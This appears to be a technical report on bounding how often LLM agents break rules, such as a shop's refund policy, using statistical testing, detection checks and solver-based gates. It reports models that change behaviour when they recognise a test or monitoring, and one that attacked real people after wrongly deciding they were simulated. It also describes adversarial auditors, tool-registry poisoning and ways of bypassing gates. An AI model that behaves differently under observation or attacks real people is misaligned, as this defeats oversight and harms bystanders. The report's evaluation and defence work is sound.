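### The argument that testing cannot show very low rates

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical methods cannot feasibly quantify the reliability of such software because they would require an impractical amount of testing. For example, Rabanser and colleagues cite an aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, supporting this target with 95% confidence would take three billion hours without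 a catastrophic error, or about 340,000 years on one system and 34 years on 10,000 systems running at once.

Butler and Finelli object to the shortcut of running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates, because it assumes that the programs fail independently and experiments cannot justify that assumption at such low rates. The same objection applies to a pair of language models. If an agent breaks a rule in 0.1% of episodes and a second model misses 0.1% of violations, the rate of uncaught violations is one in a million episodes only if the 0.1% miss rate also holds for the violations this agent commits.

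Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered evidence besides testing, including models of how reliability grows as developers fix faults, and arguments from good engineering practice. They found that combining these sources raises the reliability one can demonstrate, but not to the ultra-high levels that some critical systems require.

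Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A RAND Corporation study calculated that a fleet of driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe. Showing a 20% improvement on human drivers, allowing for some fatalities, would take about 5 billion miles.

The argument depends on how low the tolerable rate is. It applies when an organisation can't accept even one violation in millions of episodes, but it doesn't rule out testing an agent against a limit of 0.01%.

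### Conservative Bayesian inference

The RAND calculation leaves out anything known about the cars before the road tests. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2020) adds that knowledge with a method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is at most ε", because the arbitrary details of a complete prior distribution could decide the result. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that belief gives the lowest confidence in the claim after testing.

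With no failures, the least favourable prior puts all of the 90% exactly at ε and the remaining 10% just above the limit p that the assessor wants to show. If θ is the prior confidence, the confidence after n clean tests is

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Suppose the shop wants 95% confidence that its violation rate is at most 0.1%, and has prior evidence that the rate is at most 0.001%. If that evidence makes the shop 90% confident in the lower figure, it needs 755 clean episodes instead of 2,995. If it makes the shop only 10% confident, it needs 5,191. In the driverless-car example, with ε at a hundredth of the human fatality rate, 90% prior confidence requires 69 million miles and 10% requires 476 million, compared with RAND's 275 million.

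A strong prior therefore saves three quarters of the testing, but somebody has to justify it. Zhao and colleagues have in mind a car with a separate safety system that can stop it and is simple enough to verify by conventional methods. If an agent's only protection is an instruction in its prompt, it is hard to see what would justify 90% confidence in a rate of one in 100,000. Zhao and colleagues say that supporting strong enough priors for driverless cars is an unsolved problem. No amount of testing without violations can support a limit below ε, because the prior gives no reason to believe in any lower rate.

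A single violation also greatly increases the number of episodes the method requires. After a violation, the least favourable prior moves the 90% from ε to the lowest rate the assessor considers possible. A violation would be almost impossible at that rate, so seeing one is strong evidence against the favourable part of the prior. If the shop sets the lowest possible rate at one in a billion, one violation raises the requirement from 755 episodes to about 14,600, compared with about 4,700 for a standard confidence bound.

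### Importance sampling and stratified testing

Another way to measure lower rates is importance sampling, which means testing risky situations more often than they occur in deployment and then correcting for the difference. If P(x) is the probability of situation x in deployment and Q(x) is its probability in the test, each episode in situation x gets the weight P(x)/Q(x). The estimated violation rate is the sum of the weights of the violating episodes, divided by the total number of episodes.

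Suppose one customer in 1,000 asks for a refund to a forbidden account, the agent agrees 1% of the time, and no other customer triggers a violation. The true rate is 0.001%. In 2,000 ordinary test conversations, the shop would expect 0.02 violations, so it would almost certainly see none. If half of the 2,000 conversations contain forbidden requests instead, it can expect ten violations. Each violation has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 10 × 0.002/2,000, or 0.001%, which matches the true rate.

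The other 1,000 conversations have a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2. A single violation among them would raise the estimate from 0.001% to about 0.1%. With none, the estimate doesn't change, but 1,000 clean conversations cannot rule out a rate of 0.3% among ordinary customers. If the shop computes a separate bound for each group and splits the 5% error equally between them, the combined upper bound is 0.37%. That is worse than the 0.15% it would get from 2,000 clean conversations drawn from ordinary traffic.

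Importance sampling can thus give a much better estimate without giving a better bound. To lower the bound, the shop needs independent grounds for believing that the situations it tests less often are safe. It can use those grounds in stratified testing, which divides the traffic into groups and tests each one separately. Suppose 95% of conversations are with customers who have no delivered order, and the return tool always fails for them, so those conversations cannot break the refund rule. If 3,000 conversations from the other 5% are clean, the rate in that group is at most 0.1%, and the overall rate is at most 0.005%. Ordinary sampling would need about 60,000 clean conversations for the same bound.

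Kim and colleagues tested importance sampling on school mathematics problems, with about 100,000 variants of each problem. An algorithm learned which variants a model tended to get wrong and sampled them more often. Errors were highly concentrated. On one problem, 82% of the errors of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, came from variants containing the fraction 2/7. The method needed up to 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling to produce an equally narrow interval, but it saved no runs where errors were spread out.

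To check the intervals, Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure 100 times and compared the results with a reference rate from a billion resampled outputs. They reported only the settings in which close to 99% of the intervals contained that rate. An organisation that does not already know the true rate cannot select settings this way, so it cannot be sure that its own interval is reliable. Most of the error rates were also between 0.01% and a few per cent, well above the one in 100,000 in the paper's title.

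In *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, DNV, a company that certifies industrial systems, recommends always drawing part of the test from ordinary conditions, as Kim and colleagues did. This keeps the weights from becoming extreme when the search has missed a failure-prone region. DNV also lists what the resulting bound assumes, including a realistic simulator and a correct description of normal use.

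Angell and colleagues apply the same idea to the model's outputs. They alter a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, then sample from the altered model. They weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. With 500 samples per query, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Their estimates for five small open models generally agreed with direct counts from 10,000 samples.

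The check leaves out the rarest cases, because Angell and colleagues excluded queries for which the direct count was zero. For one query, their method gave a probability of 5 in a trillion, which 10,000 samples are too few to confirm. When they reworded that query without adversarial intent, one version had a probability of 0.15%. The method also needs access to the model's weights, and they tested it only on single answers. They give a formula for longer conversations, but it multiplies the probability ratios from every turn, so a few episodes could easily dominate the estimate.

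An estimated rate of zero can result from a failed search rather than a safe model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared estimation methods on very small language models for which the true probabilities, between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, were available. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling over inputs often found no input that produced them, so it estimated their probability as zero.

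### Reaching a rare event in stages

Parulekar and Liu's own method reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that needs only a model's answers, so it also works on commercial models. This version starts with random prompts, keeps those with the most severe responses, generates variations whose responses are at least as severe, and repeats. If four stages each keep the top 10%, and 20% of the last set reach the target severity, the estimated probability is 0.1^4 × 0.2, or 0.002%.

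This requires a graded measure of severity, and Eshra and colleagues use the response's length and how repetitive it is. A refund either goes to a permitted account or it doesn't, so the shop would first have to invent a score for how close the agent came to breaking the rule. Eshra and colleagues also use artificial strings of tokens as prompts, and they warn against reading the results as estimates of how often a behaviour occurs in deployment.

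### Extrapolating from rare outputs

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast behaviour that may not appear in the test at all. For each query, they measure the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Even a tiny probability can be measured, for instance when the model's token probabilities are available. They then look at how the largest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries.

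They convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare such scores are. The line implies that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the worst query's −ln p by the same factor. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the pattern continues, the worst query in 10,000 has a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in a million about 6.5%.

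Jones and colleagues compared such forecasts with measured values for up to 90,000 queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological instructions were within a factor of ten of the measured value. Across a wider range of settings, 72% were that close, and 34% of all forecasts were too low. Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular sentence, which is easier to compute than the probability of any harmful answer. Angell and colleagues later made similar forecasts from their importance-sampling estimates. These forecasts matched the results on unseen queries well, but the unseen set was only a little over twice the size of the test set.

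The forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and that the trend in the ten highest scores continues. They have no confidence level, so a forecast of 0.01% is not an upper bound.

Even direct sampling can miss by more than its statistical error. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) forecast violation rates by having unreleased OpenAI models respond to real users' earlier conversations, then compared the forecasts with the rates measured after release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often the model would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The measured rate was 35.2 cases per 100,000, 21 times the forecast of 1.7, mainly because the test environment differed from the real one. Williams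 and colleagues suggest stratified sampling for failures as rare as one in 10 million conversations, but reweighting the results would not correct an error caused by the test environment.

For an agent, extrapolation may not save any testing. Without access to token probabilities, the shop would have to rerun each conversation many times to measure how often it goes wrong. Running 1,000 conversations 100 times each takes 100,000 episodes. If the shop instead ran 100,000 different conversations and found no violations, it would have an upper bound of 0.003% on the violation rate without assuming anything about the trend.

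## Checking whether the test episodes support the bound

An upper bound of 0.003% from 100,000 clean conversations holds only if the conversations are independent draws from the deployment distribution and the shop notices every violation in them. If one of these assumptions fails, the violation rate in use can be far above the bound, and the shop can't tell from the count.

### Repeated runs of the same task

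Writing a test task takes more work than running it, so testers often run each task many times. Suppose the shop writes 50 tasks, runs each one 20 times and finds no violations. With n = 1,000, the exact formula gives a bound of 0.3%. But the shop has tried only 50 different situations. If a request that appears in none of the 50 tasks makes the agent break the rule every time, rerunning those tasks will never reveal it.

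The size of the problem depends on how much the tasks differ in risk. Let p_i be the probability of a violation on task i, and p the average over all tasks. The correlation between two runs of the same task is

ρ = Var(p_i) / [p(1 − p)]

If every task is equally risky, ρ is 0. If the agent always breaks the rule on some tasks and never on the others, ρ is 1. With m runs per task and n episodes in total, the variance of the observed violation rate is

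p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first factor is the variance for independent episodes. The second, the design effect, accounts for the correlation between each run and the m − 1 other runs of its task. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent episodes that would be equally informative. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 10.5, so the 1,000 episodes have an effective sample size of about 95.

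| Correlation ρ | Effective sample size | 95% bound with no violations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 0.1 | 345 | 0.87% |
| 0.5 | 95 | 3.1% |
| 1 | 50 | 5.8% |

The design effect corrects for variance, so applying it to a test with no violations is an approximation, but a direct calculation gives a similar figure. Suppose the agent breaks the rule half the time on a few bad tasks and never on the rest, which makes ρ roughly 0.5. Twenty runs of a bad task will almost certainly include a violation, so 50 tasks without one imply that at most 5.8% of tasks are bad. The violation rate is then at most half that, or 2.9%.

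After a clean test, the shop cannot estimate ρ, because every outcome is the same. The cautious choice is to count 50 tasks and report a bound of 5.8%, which is valid for any ρ. This treats each task as one trial that fails if any of its 20 runs contains a violation. The bound on the share of tasks that fail is 5.8%, and the violation rate per episode cannot be higher than that share. If the shop instead ran 1,000 different tasks once each and found no violations, the bound would be 0.3%. The tasks would have to be separate draws from the traffic, since 1,000 rewordings of 50 templates would again give correlated outcomes.

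The 0.3% from the repeated runs is still a correct bound on the average violation rate over those 50 tasks. It can be useful for checking a new version of the agent on the same benchmark, but it doesn't cover the other tasks customers will bring.

When a test contains violations, we can measure how strongly they cluster. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 small open models that decide, item by item, whether to carry out requests such as refunds. For several of the models, it compared two conditions, each with 192 episodes (24 task instances run eight times each). It computed confidence intervals with a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws instances at random with replacement, keeps all the runs of an instance together, and records how much the result varies.

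For Qwen3.5-4B, violations rose from 2 to 58 of 192 between the conditions, an increase of 29 percentage points with a bootstrap interval of 13.5 to 46.4 points. Treating the episodes as independent would narrow the interval to about 23 to 36 points. This difference in width implies a design effect of about 6 and a ρ of about 0.7. The same calculation for Qwen3.5-9B gives a ρ of about 0.4, so the value of 0.5 in the shop's example is realistic.

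The bootstrap doesn't help when a run has no violations, because resampling zeros produces only zeros. Where one condition had no violations, Tian and colleagues added a permutation test, in which the strength of the evidence depends on the number of *instances* with a violation. Gemma-4-E4B had 58 violations in 1,536 episodes, with a p-value of 0.058. Qwen3.8-27B had only 17, but its p-value was 0.0009. Their formula implies that the 58 violations came from about five instances and the 17 from about eleven.

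### Earlier decisions in the same session

Decisions within one session can also affect each other, even when every earlier decision was correct. In the main experiment by Tian and colleagues, the agent worked through a queue of ten items. It had to withhold the seventh, which could be, for example, a refund above the approval limit without a manager's approval. The third item was either an ordinary one or a look-alike, to which the same kind of restriction had applied but been lifted. For example, if the look-alike was a large refund that a manager had approved, the agent was correct to pay it.

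After a look-alike, all 13 models broke the rule on the seventh item more often. The most affected, Nemotron-3.5, went from 84 violations to 813 in 1,536 episodes. Qwen3.5-9B went from 1 violation to 45 in 192 episodes. The least affected model's violation rate rose by 0.3 percentage points. When Tian and colleagues edited the history so that the agent appeared to have skipped the look-alike, it became more likely to skip the restricted item as well. Writing each item's status beside it removed at least 87% of the effect in every model they tested this way. The agents seem to have carried over their earlier decision instead of checking the new item.

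Most of these experiments used synthetic queues and models with their reasoning mode switched off. The effect also appeared in four models with reasoning on, in the telecom part of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Nemotron-3.5's violations there rose from 18 to 237 in 384 episodes. But none of seven models showed a clear effect in a set of tasks about sending out contracts.

A shop that tests each refund in a fresh session might therefore measure one violation in 192 and then deploy the agent in long sessions where the rate is nearly one in four. Counting violations per session instead of per call helps only if the test sessions are as long and as varied as real ones.

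### When deployment differs from the test

The look-alikes are an example of a difference between the test distribution and the deployment distribution. We can put a limit on the harm such a difference can do. Let D(x) be the probability of situation x in the test, D′(x) its probability in deployment, and v(x) the probability that the agent breaks the rule in that situation. Then

deployed rate − tested rate = Σ [D′(x) − D(x)] v(x)

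Since v(x) lies between 0 and 1, the sum is largest if the agent always breaks the rule in situations that are more common in deployment and never in the others. In that case the sum equals the total probability by which D′ exceeds D, which is called the total variation distance, d. If p is the upper bound from the test, it follows that

deployed rate ≤ p + d

Suppose 2,995 test conversations without a violation support an upper bound of 0.1% on the violation rate, but 1% of real traffic is of a kind the test left out, such as customers who write in another language. If the other 99% matches the test, the deployed rate is at most 0.99 × 0.1% + 1%, or about 1.1%, since every conversation in the untested 1% could contain a violation. Testing more conversations of the kind already covered cannot lower this bound below 1%.

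Testing the missing kind helps much more. If the shop splits the 5% error equally between the two groups, 3,688 clean conversations of the old kind and 368 of the new kind give bounds of 0.1% and 1%. The combined bound is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 1%, or 0.11%, which is a tenth of the bound without the 368 extra conversations.

The distance formula gives a very loose bound when deployment contains the same situations as the test in different proportions. Suppose returns rise from 5% of conversations to 15% after the holidays, and nothing else changes. The distance is 10 points, so the formula gives a bound of 10.1%. A second formula gives a tighter bound. If no situation is more than w times as common in deployment as in the test, the deployed rate is at most w × p. Returns are three times as common as before, so w is 3 and the bound is 0.3%.

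Both formulas assume the worst about the agent, so the actual rate may be much lower than the bound. If 10% of sessions contain a look-alike and the test had none, the distance is 10 points. Qwen3.5-9B's observed rates were 0.5% without a look-alike and 23.4% with one, so its overall rate would be 2.8%. Adding the distance to 0.5% gives a bound of 10.5%.

The shop can sort test and real conversations into categories and compare each category's share of the two sets. This finds missing categories but gives only a lower bound on d, because conversations within a category may also differ. The shop can also train a classifier to tell the two sets apart. If the classifier is right 70% of the time on an equal mix of unseen conversations, d is at least 2 × 0.7 − 1, or 0.4. Simulated customers often write differently from real ones, so d could easily be close to 1. The shop would then have to argue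 that the differences in style don't affect whether the agent breaks the rule, or draw its test conversations from real traffic.

### Violations that the checker misses

If the checker catches a share s of violations, the test bounds the rate of *detected* violations, and the shop has to divide that bound by s to get a bound on the rate of all violations. A bound of 1% becomes about 1.1% if the checker catches 90% of violations and 2% if it catches half.

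Measuring s requires comparing the checker with trusted labels. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this with a monitor that looks for cheating by AI models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes running the monitor on manually identified examples of cheating to estimate its miss rate. AISI still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error for a language model judge. Their test environment is a flight-booking agent with 20 policies, and during training the judge scored four that need interpretation, such as whether the agent obtained explicit confirmation before changing a booking. Two of the researchers labelled 208 instances by hand and disagreed on only one. On the other 207, the judge caught 38 of 42 violations, or 90%. But it also flagged 121 of the 165 compliant instances, so only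 24% of its flags were correct, and none of those for the confirmation policy were.

The judge's agreement with the human labels was 39.6%, although repeated calls in an earlier check had given the same label more than 90% of the time. A judge can make the same mistake consistently, so consistent labels are weak evidence of accuracy.

False alarms leave an upper bound valid but make it useless unless people review the flagged cases. At this judge's false-alarm rate, a reviewer would have to read about 220 of 300 compliant conversations. Missed violations can make the bound invalid, and the judge's 90% detection rate is only an estimate, with a 95% interval from 78% to 96%. Suppose the shop used this judge on 300 conversations and reviewers found no violations among those it flagged. If the shop allows 2.5% error for the violation count and 2.5% for the judge's detection rate, the bound on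 detected violations is 1.22%. Dividing by 0.78, the low end of the judge's interval, gives a bound of 1.6% on all violations, compared with 1.0% for a perfect checker. If another 1% of traffic is of an untested kind, the bound rises to 2.6%.

This also assumes that the judge is as good at catching the shop's violations as it is at catching those in the labelled sample. With only 42 labelled violations across four policies, the sample provides little evidence about any single policy.

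A final-state check compares the database at the end of an episode with the correct result. It can work very well for the refund rule if the database records where each refund went. It may catch no violations of a rule about procedure, such as asking for confirmation before a return, in which case s is 0 and no number of clean episodes supports any bound.

To check whether the agent followed procedure, the shop needs to examine the whole sequence of tool calls. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) generates such checks automatically from written manuals. A language model writes a test scenario and a set of conditions on the tool calls. For example, the agent must check the inventory before assigning a warehouse picker, or must not create a purchase order for a monitor that is in stock. Separately, the model describes when the manual permits each tool and what the tool changes. The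 SMT solver Z3 then looks for disagreements between the checks and this description.

If a sequence of calls passes the checks but breaks the description, a check may be missing or the description may be too strict. If it fits the description but fails exactly one check, that check may be too strict. The system tries to repair such conflicts for up to five rounds and leaves unresolved cases for people to review. In six domains, Anand and colleagues generated 703 test cases and kept 285, or 41%. They inspected the cases that had passed automatically, removed a few faulty ones, and found none in which the model had made the same mistake in both the checks and the description.

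The resulting checks give the same verdict every time, but Anand and colleagues do not measure what share of violations they miss, so there is no value of s to divide by. The solver compares two readings of the manual, but the same language model produced both, so they could share a misunderstanding. The solver also considers only sequences of up to 16 calls. Many failed checks are not violations in the sense of this report. Of 10,895 failed checks across six agents, 76% were for calls the agent never made, which may just mean that it didn't finish the task. To bound violations of a safety property, the shop would have to count only the failures in which the agent made a forbidden call or made a call too early.

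### Users who look for a violation

A fraudster with a trick like the PayPal refund can choose the situation x with the highest v(x), however rare it is in ordinary traffic. The distance between ordinary traffic and such a user's conversations may be close to 1, and a bound of p + 1 is useless because a violation rate can't exceed 1. More testing on ordinary traffic doesn't fix this, because three million conversations could all be clean even if one customer in two million uses a wording that works every time.

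If the shop knows that at most 0.2% of its conversations come from such users, and the bound for everyone else is 0.1%, it can still bound the overall rate at about 0.3%. But this depends on the share staying at or below 0.2%, and more people tend to try a trick that works.

A user can also ask again. If each request has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 14 requests succeeds is above 50%. Tian and colleagues sent the same forbidden request ten times, each time in a new session. Nemotron-3.5 granted it at least once for 18% of items without a look-alike in the queue and for 75% of items with one. The risk is lower than the average rate suggests when an agent is much more likely to grant requests on some items than on others. This was true of Qwen3.5-4B, which granted about 30% of single requests after a look-alike. Ten independent requests at that rate would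 have a 97% chance of at least one success, but Tian and colleagues directly measured a 45% chance on new items.

Organisations can search for such weaknesses with an automated auditor. Mishra and colleagues trained a small language model, with 4 billion parameters, to play a customer who tries to make the flight-booking agent break its policies. This auditor saw only the conversation. During training it earned full credit the first time it triggered a violation of a given policy, half credit the second time, and none after that, which encouraged it to find different violations. It also earned credit for reaching deeper parts of the booking process and for writing like a real customer.

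In 50 test conversations, scored by fixed rules instead of the faulty judge, the best trained auditors triggered violations of 11 of the 20 policies. A set of scripted conversations triggered violations of 1 policy, and an untrained 30-billion-parameter auditor triggered violations of 7. Trained auditors also found violations of 8 policies in an agent based on a different model, compared with 1 for the scripts. On τ-bench, training raised the number of violations in 50 conversations from 13 to 29, but the number of policies violated rose only from 2 to 3 out of 10.

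These numbers are lower bounds on what a determined user could find. In the main experiment, over 90% of the agent's tool calls were flight searches, and it rarely booked anything, so several severe policies about bookings went largely untested. A simulated customer who was trying to complete a trip reached 12 policies, one more than the best trained auditors, because it got as far as booking. The result also depends on the auditor's ability, so a better auditor might find violations where another found none. On τ-bench, a smaller trained auditor found 7 violations, while the larger one found 29.

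Another approach is to define a distribution of attacks and compute a confidence bound for it. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025) does this for agents that choose from a registry where outsiders can publish tools. Each trial has ten rounds. In the first, a language model adds five misleading tools to a pool of 300, and the agent picks a tool. Before each later round, the model is shown the agent's last pick and replaces its five tools with new ones. The trial counts as a success only if the agent picks a suitable tool in every round.

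Each trial starts afresh with a new user request and a new sequence of tools, so the trials are independent and the Clopper–Pearson method applies. From 1,000 trials, Yeon and colleagues found with 95% confidence that the agent's chance of success is at most about 20% under two kinds of attack. One adds tools with labels such as "[official]" to make them look authoritative, and the other crowds out the right tool with near-duplicates.

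This bound shows that the agent is fragile. Showing that an agent is safe would require an upper bound on its chance of *failure*, which the same method could provide. For example, 1,000 trials without a failure would put the failure rate at no more than 0.3%. The 20% also reflects a strict definition of success. An agent with an independent 85% chance of choosing well in each round would get through all ten rounds only 20% of the time.

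Even a favourable certificate would cover only attacks drawn from the stated distribution, just as a test on the shop's ordinary traffic would not cover a fraudster. Yeon and colleagues, for instance, exclude optimised strings of odd characters because a publisher would lack the access needed to find them and a reviewer might reject them.

### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may behave differently because it realises it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes pre-release tests which indicate that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. A Chinese news report on the same research, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), mentions that models sometimes changed their behaviour depending on whether they were being monitored. Anthropic's own audits of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 offer more direct evidence. An investigator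 with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored whether awareness of the test was connected to a concrete choice. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), 43% of transcripts met that standard, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about how large the effect was or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

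Without that information, the shop can only work out a worst case. Suppose its agent always follows the rule when it recognises a test, and customers meet the agent as it behaves when it does not. Then only the test conversations in which it did not recognise the test are informative about how it treats customers. If the agent recognised the test in 43% of 300 clean conversations, 171 remain and the bound rises from 1.0% to 1.7%. If it recognised the test in 90%, only 30 remain and the bound is 9.5%. Even these bounds assume that the remaining conversations are otherwise typical.

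Recognition can also accompany worse behaviour. During a security evaluation at AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to carry out a supply-chain attack (compromising software that others rely on) against real people unconnected to the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

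Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. In the shop's tests, a forbidden refund counts as a violation whether or not the agent believed the customer was real. Leaving it out would bias the count downwards, because an agent that mistook a real customer for a simulated one would send real money.

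A better check is to run the same tasks in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one as realistic as possible, and compare the violation rates. Replaying real customers' conversations, as Williams and colleagues did for OpenAI's models, removes some signs of a test. If the two rates are similar, recognising the test matters less, although the agent may have recognised both versions as tests.

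### Changes after the test

A bound depends on the model, prompt and tools, but also on settings that may seem unimportant, such as how the model randomly picks each word from its predicted probabilities. Tian and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-9B with two such settings, using the same prompt and type of task. When the queue had no look-alike, the model broke the rule in 1 of 192 episodes with the more restrictive setting and in 18 of 192 with the less restrictive one.

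A change intended to make an agent safer can make it less safe. Tian and colleagues found that further training on a better model's decisions almost eliminated the violations after look-alikes. But when they left the look-alikes out of the training examples, the share of episodes without a violation fell from 81.8% to 42.1% for one model, granite-4.2-8B. A prompt instruction to check each item's status removed most of the look-alikes' effect in one experiment but failed in another.

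No general formula converts a bound for one version into a bound for the next, because the new version may have an entirely different v(x) for every situation. The shop should therefore record the model version, prompt, tools and sampling settings with each bound, and decide in advance which changes call for a new test. If the agent chooses tools from an open registry, people outside the shop's control can change its behaviour by publishing new ones, as in the trials by Yeon and colleagues. Adding a gate is also a change, because the agent reads the gate's refusals and may respond with calls it would not otherwise have made.

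## Enforcing a constraint with a solver or gate

An enforced claim doesn't depend on the test distribution or the model version. To support one, an organisation has to write the specification, supply it with correct facts and make sure no call can bypass the gate.

### From a written rule to a blocked call

The first step is to pick out the rules that a gate can check. A gate inspects tool calls, so it can check a rule about refunds but not one about politeness. *LEANGUARD* (2026) covers only the parts of τ²-bench's retail, airline and telecom policies that tool calls can break. A language model drafted the specifications from the policy text, and people corrected them by hand. The final specifications contain 45 rules for 43 tools, in 583 lines of Lean, a language for writing programs and machine-checked proofs about them.

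*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) writes the airline and retail policies in Datalog, a logic-based query language. In *interwhen* (2026), a language model turns each rule into a function. For one refund rule, it produced `check_refund_mode`, which takes the order, the payment source and the refund target, and runs before the tool that cancels an order. A model can also write such a function in Lean, with a proof that the function matches a formal specification. But a model also writes the specification, so the proof can hold even if the specification misstates the policy.

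The next step is to list the values that the specification needs and where the gate will get each one. The refund rule needs three:

| Value | Source |
|---|---|
| Payment method that will receive the refund | Argument of the proposed call |
| Original payment method | Order record |
| Whether the receiving method is a gift card the customer already has | Customer profile |

Some rules, such as requiring confirmation before a return, depend on what the customer has said, which the shop's database doesn't record. Kamath and colleagues therefore give the agent a tool, `action_confirmed`, that records the customer's approval in the history the gate reads. The gate can then guarantee that the agent recorded an approval before the return, but not that the customer gave one.

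Every call also has to pass through the gate. In τ²-bench, all the agent's tool calls go through one function, and *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) installs a gate by overriding that function. If a proposed change to the database would break a rule, the agent gets an ordinary error message instead of a result. An agent that could also reach the database through a terminal could bypass such a gate.

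The agent can usually propose another call after a refusal, so the designer has to limit the number of attempts. The designer also has to decide what happens if the gate crashes. The gates that Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested in *Reason Less, Verify More* let the call through when they crash, so that a bug in a gate doesn't block legitimate work. With such a gate, the claim that the constraint is enforced also assumes that the gate never crashes on a forbidden call.

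### The refund rule as a formula

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver takes a formula about numbers, strings and other data and looks for values that make it true. The widely used solver Z3 returns `sat` if such values exist and `unsat` if it proves that none do. According to *Sequent-Prover* (2026), it can also return `unknown` if its procedure is incomplete or runs out of time, or an error if it cannot interpret the formula.

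In Z3's input language, the refund rule could look like this:

```
(declare-const method String)
(declare-const original String)
(declare-const gift_card_on_file Bool)
(assert (or (= method original) gift_card_on_file))
```

The first three lines name the values from the table above. The fourth is the rule itself.

Suppose a customer paid with a card that the shop's records list as `credit_card_4421`, and the agent proposes a refund to that card. The gate adds the facts and runs the solver:

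```
(assert (= original "credit_card_4421"))
(assert (= method "credit_card_4421"))
(assert (= gift_card_on_file false))
(check-sat)
```

All the assertions can be true together, so Z3 returns `sat` and the gate allows the call.

If the agent proposes a refund to PayPal instead, `method` becomes `"paypal_9497703"`. That value doesn't equal `original` and isn't a gift card, so both halves of the rule are false. Z3 returns `unsat` and the gate blocks the call. Z3 can also return an unsatisfiable core, a set of assertions that cannot all be true. Here the core is the rule and all three facts, and the gate can pass this core to the agent as the reason for the refusal.

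This query checks whether the call can comply with the rule. The gate could instead assert the rule's negation and check whether the call can break it. Both checks lead to the same decision if every value is known, but they may not if a value is missing. For example, if the database lookup fails and the gate leaves out the line about `original`, Z3 can assign `original` any value, including the PayPal account.

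| Proposed refund | Can it comply? | Can it break the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| To the original card | `sat` | `unsat` |
| To PayPal | `unsat` | `sat` |
| To PayPal, original method missing | `sat` | `sat` |

In the last case, a gate that allows any call that can comply with the rule would send the money to PayPal. It is safer to allow a call only when Z3 proves that it cannot break the rule, and to refuse it on `unknown` or an error.

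When every value is known, an ordinary if-statement can check the refund rule as well as a solver can. A solver is more useful when some values are still unknown, for instance because a rule concerns later calls, or when we want to check a plan or a set of rules for all possible inputs.

### Checking one call at a time

*Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) uses the Z3 solver to check the τ²-bench airline agent's tool calls before they execute. The agent has 13 tools and a 1,242-word policy. For each tool that the policy restricts, an expert lists the variables that Z3 needs and the predicate that must be true. When the agent proposes a call, a language model (GPT-4o) fills in the variables from the conversation and the call's arguments. If Z3 returns `sat`, the call executes. If it returns `unsat`, the agent receives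 the unsatisfiable core and can revise its plan up to three times before control returns to the user.

Z3's reasoning is reliable in this design, but its facts come from a language model. If GPT-4o misreads the time of a booking, Z3 will reason correctly from the wrong time. The gate also checks whether a call can comply, so a value that GPT-4o left out would make the call more likely to pass.

Translating the policy took four attempts. When a language model wrote the formulas directly, they often contained syntax errors. Returning Z3's error messages to the model fixed the syntax, but the formulas still omitted many constraints. A reasoning tool from Amazon's cloud service covered about 95% of the policy, as judged by a language model, but left many rules too loose. The final version added custom prompts and manual corrections.

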